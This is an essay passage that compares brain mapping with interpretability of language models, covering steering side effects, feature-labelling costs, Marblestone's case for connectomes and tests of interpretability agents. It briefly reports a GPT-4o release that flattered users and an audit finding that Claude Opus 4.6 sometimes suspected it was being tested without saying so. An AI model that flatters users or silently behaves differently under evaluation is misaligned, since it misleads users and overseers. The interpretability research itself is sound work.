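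*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested linear probes and sparse autoencoders on artificial data, leaving certain combinations of concepts out of the training. Both methods failed on the missing combinations, even though the training had included each concept separately.

Steering adds a risk of side effects. In AxBench, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions, whichever method supplied the direction. The two-unit model shows one way this can happen. If unit 1 also represents how formal a text is, adding 5v to make the model more truthful raises formality by 3, because v's component along unit 1 is 0.6. Likewise, adding 5 to formality would raise the truth score by 3.

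In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three language models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, meaning that steering one behaviour could change a second much more than steering the second changed the first. Overlap between two directions is the same both ways, so it cannot fully explain these effects. Ong and colleagues could still largely predict them, including whether steering would strengthen or weaken another behaviour, which they forecast from the unsteered model's activations.

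## Which parts of the precedent carry over to artificial networks

The results on probes, steering and feature dictionaries come from artificial networks, so they bear directly on the fourth premise of the argument from precedent. Assessing the third premise, that artificial networks resemble nervous systems in the respects that matter, requires comparing the two. Chris Olah, who launched the Circuits programme, compared them in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay on why his job was much easier than a neuroscientist's.

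### What AI researchers get free

Most of the six advantages on Olah's list remove an obstacle that has slowed research on animals. Researchers studying an artificial network can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise, and return later to the same, unchanged units. In animals, by contrast, Randi and colleagues needed 113 worms to test two thirds of the neuron pairs in the head. Researchers can also look up the sign and size of every weight in an artificial network, which neuroscientists would still have to estimate after finishing a connectome.

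A researcher studying an artificial network can switch off any unit, force it to be active, or edit individual weights. In 2021 Cammarata and colleagues rewrote a large part of a network from scratch and inserted their version into the model, which is a very demanding test of an explanation.

Researchers everywhere can also study the same network. Olah and his collaborators knew which unit of InceptionV1 detected cars, and anyone could examine it. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron in a mouse soon loses access to it, and other laboratories can only look for a similar neuron in another mouse. But companies keep the weights of many leading models, including Claude, private, so outsiders can't examine them.

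*Interpreting biological vs. artificial neural networks* adds that AI researchers know almost perfectly what a network's inputs and outputs are, because people designed them. Biologists are less sure what a fly senses or does, and they understand more of the neurons near its sense organs and muscles than those deep in its brain.

Olah was writing mainly about image networks, and two of the advantages he listed are weaker for language models. Image networks apply the same weights at every position in a picture, so the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct units, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. A few people could study all of those units, but nobody could study all of the tens of millions of features in a large dictionary. Olah also praised feature visualisation, which is harder to apply to text because a program can make a pixel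 slightly brighter but can't change a word slightly.

Imaging, tracing and proofreading account for nearly all of the cost of a connectome, and AI researchers with access to a network's weights don't need any of these steps. The fall in that cost from $16,500 to $100 a neuron is therefore almost no guide to the cost of explaining a language model.

A sceptic can draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. AI researchers have had all of this free for years and still haven't explained a large model, so the expensive step must be interpretation. Connectome budgets leave out this expense because they stop when the map is finished. Mapping the worm cost about $5 million, but nobody has added up the cost of forty years of experiments on what its neurons do. Jonas and Kording had the same problem on a small scale when they had complete data on a microprocessor but couldn't explain it with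 the methods they tried.

I think the sceptic is right about where the cost lies, but the argument rests mainly on the record of AI research, and connectomics adds little to it. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of a conference in Lisbon, Olah even reversed the comparison. He told the audience that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers can't understand the models, they probably can't understand brains either. If he is right that brains are harder to study, limited success with them is weak evidence about language models.

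### A mouse brain and a language model, step by step

The table compares a whole mouse brain with Gemma 2 9B, whose weights Google gives away. The mouse figures come from Payne's breakdown of Wellcome's plan. The Gemma figures are based on an assumed dictionary of 5 million features, the size for which Ameisen and colleagues estimated the computing required.

| Step | Mouse brain | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
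| Imaging | $300 million | $0 |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | $0 |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $0 |
| Recording every unit | not yet possible | close to $0 |
| Finding parts to interpret | no estimate | $11,500 |
| Labelling the parts | no estimate | $1,000 |
| Checking the labels | no estimate | $63,200 |
| Explaining how the parts produce behaviour | no estimate | no estimate |

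The prices for labels come from Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 short excerpts that activated a feature and asked it to describe what the excerpts had in common. Labeling a million features this way would cost $200.

They then checked the labels in two main ways. In "detection", a language model reads a label and decides which texts will activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it decides whether the words marked in a text are the ones that activate the feature. With 100 texts per feature, detection costs $588 and fuzzing $676 for every 100,000 features. For 5 million features, that gives

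labels: 5 × $200 = $1,000

checks: 50 × ($588 + $676) = $63,200

The total cost for Gemma, including the dictionary, is about $76,000. Checking the labels accounts for 83% of that, much as proofreading takes up most of the budget for a mouse brain. These are 2024 prices, and the same work would probably cost less now.

Labels would remain affordable for a much larger dictionary. By Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens requires about a billion active features. Labelling that many would cost $200,000 and checking the labels $12.6 million. Training the dictionary would be harder to pay for.

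The last row of the table has no estimate because nobody has done that step for a whole model, but attribution graphs give a rough idea of the labour. If a graph takes three hours at $50 an hour, and a quarter of graphs are satisfying, each satisfying account of one short prompt costs

4 × 3 × $50 = $600.

The same money would buy labels for 3 million features. So labeling a model's features is already very cheap, but working out how they combine is still slow and expensive.

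### What a label leaves out

Paulo and colleagues' labels were about as good as a person's, but they describe only part of what a feature does. Each excerpt was only 32 tokens long, so a feature that tracks something over several pages would probably get a poor label.

The labels also describe what activates a feature, but some features are easier to understand from their effects. In a 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI describes a feature that was active on various function words and punctuation marks. A language model identified no other pattern until it was also given the words the feature made more likely, including "she", "her" and "herself".

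A feature's label can score well and still mislead. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A label that described it as responding to every "stop" scored high on an early test because the test gave too little weight to false alarms. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features with label scores above 0.9 that didn't respond to any of the new texts generated to activate them. The way those texts began may explain three of these failures, but the other five look real.

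Even a perfect set of feature labels would be more like a list of cell types than an explanation of the network, because it wouldn't show how the features work together.

### Marblestone's case for mapping brains

In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Marblestone why anyone should pay for a map of a brain if complete access to artificial networks has explained so little. Marblestone runs Convergent Research, the organisation behind E11 Bio.

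Marblestone replied that people do have a useful description of a language model. They know its architecture (how its parts are arranged), its learning rule (how training changes the weights), its training data, and its loss function (which scores its errors). He would like to describe the brain in the same terms. The learned details may be too complicated for anyone to follow, but he accepts that, saying, "I don't need to understand how it computes 'Golden Gate Bridge.'"

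Patel objected that people know these things about language models because they built them, not because they read the weights. Marblestone accepted that a connectome wouldn't reveal a learning rule by itself, but he expected it to help researchers choose between existing theories by supplying a huge number of facts that a correct theory must fit. For example, it could show whether the front of the cortex connects to the hearing areas the same way it connects to the visual areas. Separate experiments could answer such questions too, but he thought they would take far longer.

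Marblestone is most interested in what trains the brain. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he writes that AI developers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have explored only a few kinds of training signal. He draws on the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a mostly innate steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem sends the rewards and other signals that the rest of the brain learns from.

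Some evidence supports this division. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there. Flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body.

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose spending $150 million over five years to map the brains of male and female mice, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. These animals have very different social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, for instance, while tree shrews are highly territorial. Marblestone and Payne hope that comparing the animals' reward circuits will suggest how to train AI systems to cooperate. Both work on cheaper ways to map brains, so they have a stake in the proposal.

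Marblestone writes that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from confirmed, and that a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligent machine. He thinks the theory has little to offer AI safety if language models can become generally intelligent without a more brain-like design. He also told Patel that the maps would come too late to matter if AI transforms the world within a few years.

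On Marblestone's argument, a map could reveal how a brain learns without explaining any particular thing it has learned. The second premise of the argument from precedent doesn't account for this kind of success. But the benefit doesn't carry over to artificial networks, because developers already have the architecture, the learning rule and the loss function as code. A complete map of a trained model would mostly show them the learned details, which Marblestone is happy to leave unexplained in a brain. He doesn't draw this conclusion, but his case for mapping brains gives some support to people who doubt that a complete map of a language model is worth its price.

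Having the code isn't always enough, though. Developers often train a chatbot with a second network that has learned to imitate people's ratings, and they may not know exactly what that network rewards. OpenAI knew how it had trained GPT-4o and still released a version that flattered its users. Predicting that kind of failure may require looking at some of the learned details.

### Size, shared units and short-lived models

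Olah's list covers the ways in which artificial networks are easier to study. In other ways they are harder, starting with their size. If the rest of the mouse brain had as many synapses per cubic millimetre as the mapped piece of visual cortex, the whole would have

523 million × (500 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 280 billion synapses.

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. A weight is much simpler than a synapse, but by a rough count of weights against synapses, GPT-3 is comparable to a mouse brain, which nobody has fully mapped. Complete connectomes exist only for far smaller networks. GPT-3 has about 560 times as many weights as the male fly has detected connections.

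Language models also mix many concepts in each unit. Some of the worm's neurons do several jobs too, but biologists can usually describe those jobs one neuron at a time. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, an online essay, suggests reasons brains might be tidier. Long or widespread computations use more energy, so a brain benefits from keeping them short and local. Its regions are also fairly specialised, so a researcher has some idea of what a neuron might be doing before recording from it.

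Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo the mixing, but the parts they find are less stable than cell types. White and colleagues' 118 neuron classes apply to any normal worm, and most of the cell types in the FlyWire female fly also appear in Berg and colleagues' male.

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) compared three dictionaries of the same layer of a model that predicts protein structures, each trained from a different random starting point. They examined 141 of the less common features in one dictionary, and only 17 had reasonably close matches in the other two. Most of the features examined therefore depended on the training run, whereas teams mapping the same worm would be expected to find mostly the same neurons.

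An unstable feature can still be meaningful. Four of the features marked zinc-binding sites in proteins, which the researchers confirmed with a protein database, but all four fell below their stability cutoff. The result also comes from one layer of an unusual model. But the problem extends beyond proteins. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a dictionary can do well on functional tests even when its features aren't reproducible.

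The animals biologists study also stay much the same. Biologists still use the worm's map forty years later, whereas developers often replace their models. Anthropic's researchers published large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. By 2026 the company was auditing Claude Opus 4.6.

Replacing a model matters less if a new map is cheap. The worm's map cost about $125,000 a year when spread over forty years. If Google replaced Gemma every year and researchers had to rebuild the $76,000 dictionary each time, they would still spend less than that per year. Replacement is a much bigger problem for circuits that take people months to work out, such as the one in Chinchilla.

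### Can software do the explaining?

Software has already cut the cost of labelling features, much as it did for tracing neurons. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that labelling 1.5 million features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. The cost of mapping a neuron took about forty years to fall by the same factor, roughly 150. The saving in labelling came largely from checking the labels more cheaply and using a cheaper language model.

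Explaining circuits is harder to automate. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so each had a right answer. One network, for example, reads a row of letters and reports what fraction so far have been "x". The agents were told which components mattered, and had to guess what each one did, test the guess by changing the network, and try again if the guess was wrong.

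The best agent sorted 79% of the components correctly into five categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. The best agent at identifying a network's overall task was right 83% of the time. The agents' written descriptions of the components were weaker, with the best agent averaging 0.59 out of 1.

Khan and colleagues also tried three of the agents on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of its 10 components. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the small networks, got only one right, because it often mistook activity that merely accompanied the answer for activity that produced it.

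The stronger agents rarely struggled to think of a sensible hypothesis. They more often failed to design a proper test of it or to write working code. When Khan and colleagues let a general coding agent work in its own way on 31 of the networks, the agent tested its explanation by changing the network in only 15 cases. In four others, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

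These agents used models from early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. Chenhao Tan argues in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by the safety organisation FAR.AI, that general coding agents can already do interpretability research and that running experiments is no longer the bottleneck. If he is right, the cost of an explanation will increasingly depend on the cost of checking it.

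People who trace neurons can usually check their software's work, because an expert can often see whether a fibre continues into the next slice. Engineers can therefore train the software on human decisions and measure how often it makes mistakes. The team behind the male fly's map could let AutoProof join fragments on its own because they could estimate its error rate.

Published analyses by human experts are the closest thing to an answer key for a circuit in a real language model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compared an agent's explanations with six such analyses, and the agent seemed competitive with the experts. But the agent used Claude Opus 4.1, which had memorised at least one of the analyses. It wasn't relying on memory alone, because its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers scrambled most of the experimental results it received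 for that circuit.

Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Experts had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a wider test of 150 texts, that token received the head's highest attention weight only 42% of the time. When an agent disagrees with an answer like that, it isn't obvious which is wrong.

Using one AI system to check another has its own problems. Jedryszek and Crook gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 five protein fragments, four of which activated a feature, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Claude was right 34% of the time, while a simple rule based only on which amino acids were present was right 36% of the time, so the test gave little evidence that Claude had recognised anything beyond that. They could check the feature descriptions separately against a protein database, which supported 11 of the 16 testable claims about biological context,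 but there is no comparable database of what goes on inside a language model.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns activations directly into sentences without a dictionary, partly because the output of earlier tools is still hard for people to read. The training favours sentences from which a program can reconstruct the activations. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. The method could save a great deal of labour, but sentences that allow reconstruction can still contain mistakes, so someone has to confirm the important findings by other means.

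The time needed for checking limits how much automation can speed up an analysis. Suppose an analysis takes three hours, including one hour of checking. If software did everything else instantly, the analysis would be only three times faster. To make it 100 times faster, the checking would have to take less than two minutes.

Haklay and colleagues suggest a check that needs neither an expert nor a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used such swaps to score how well different groupings of heads fitted five of the circuits. The experts' groupings always scored better than random ones, and the agent's average score fell in between. The swaps test only whether heads do the same job, not what that job is. But a computer can run them automatically, whereas nobody can do the equivalent with two neurons in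 a mouse.
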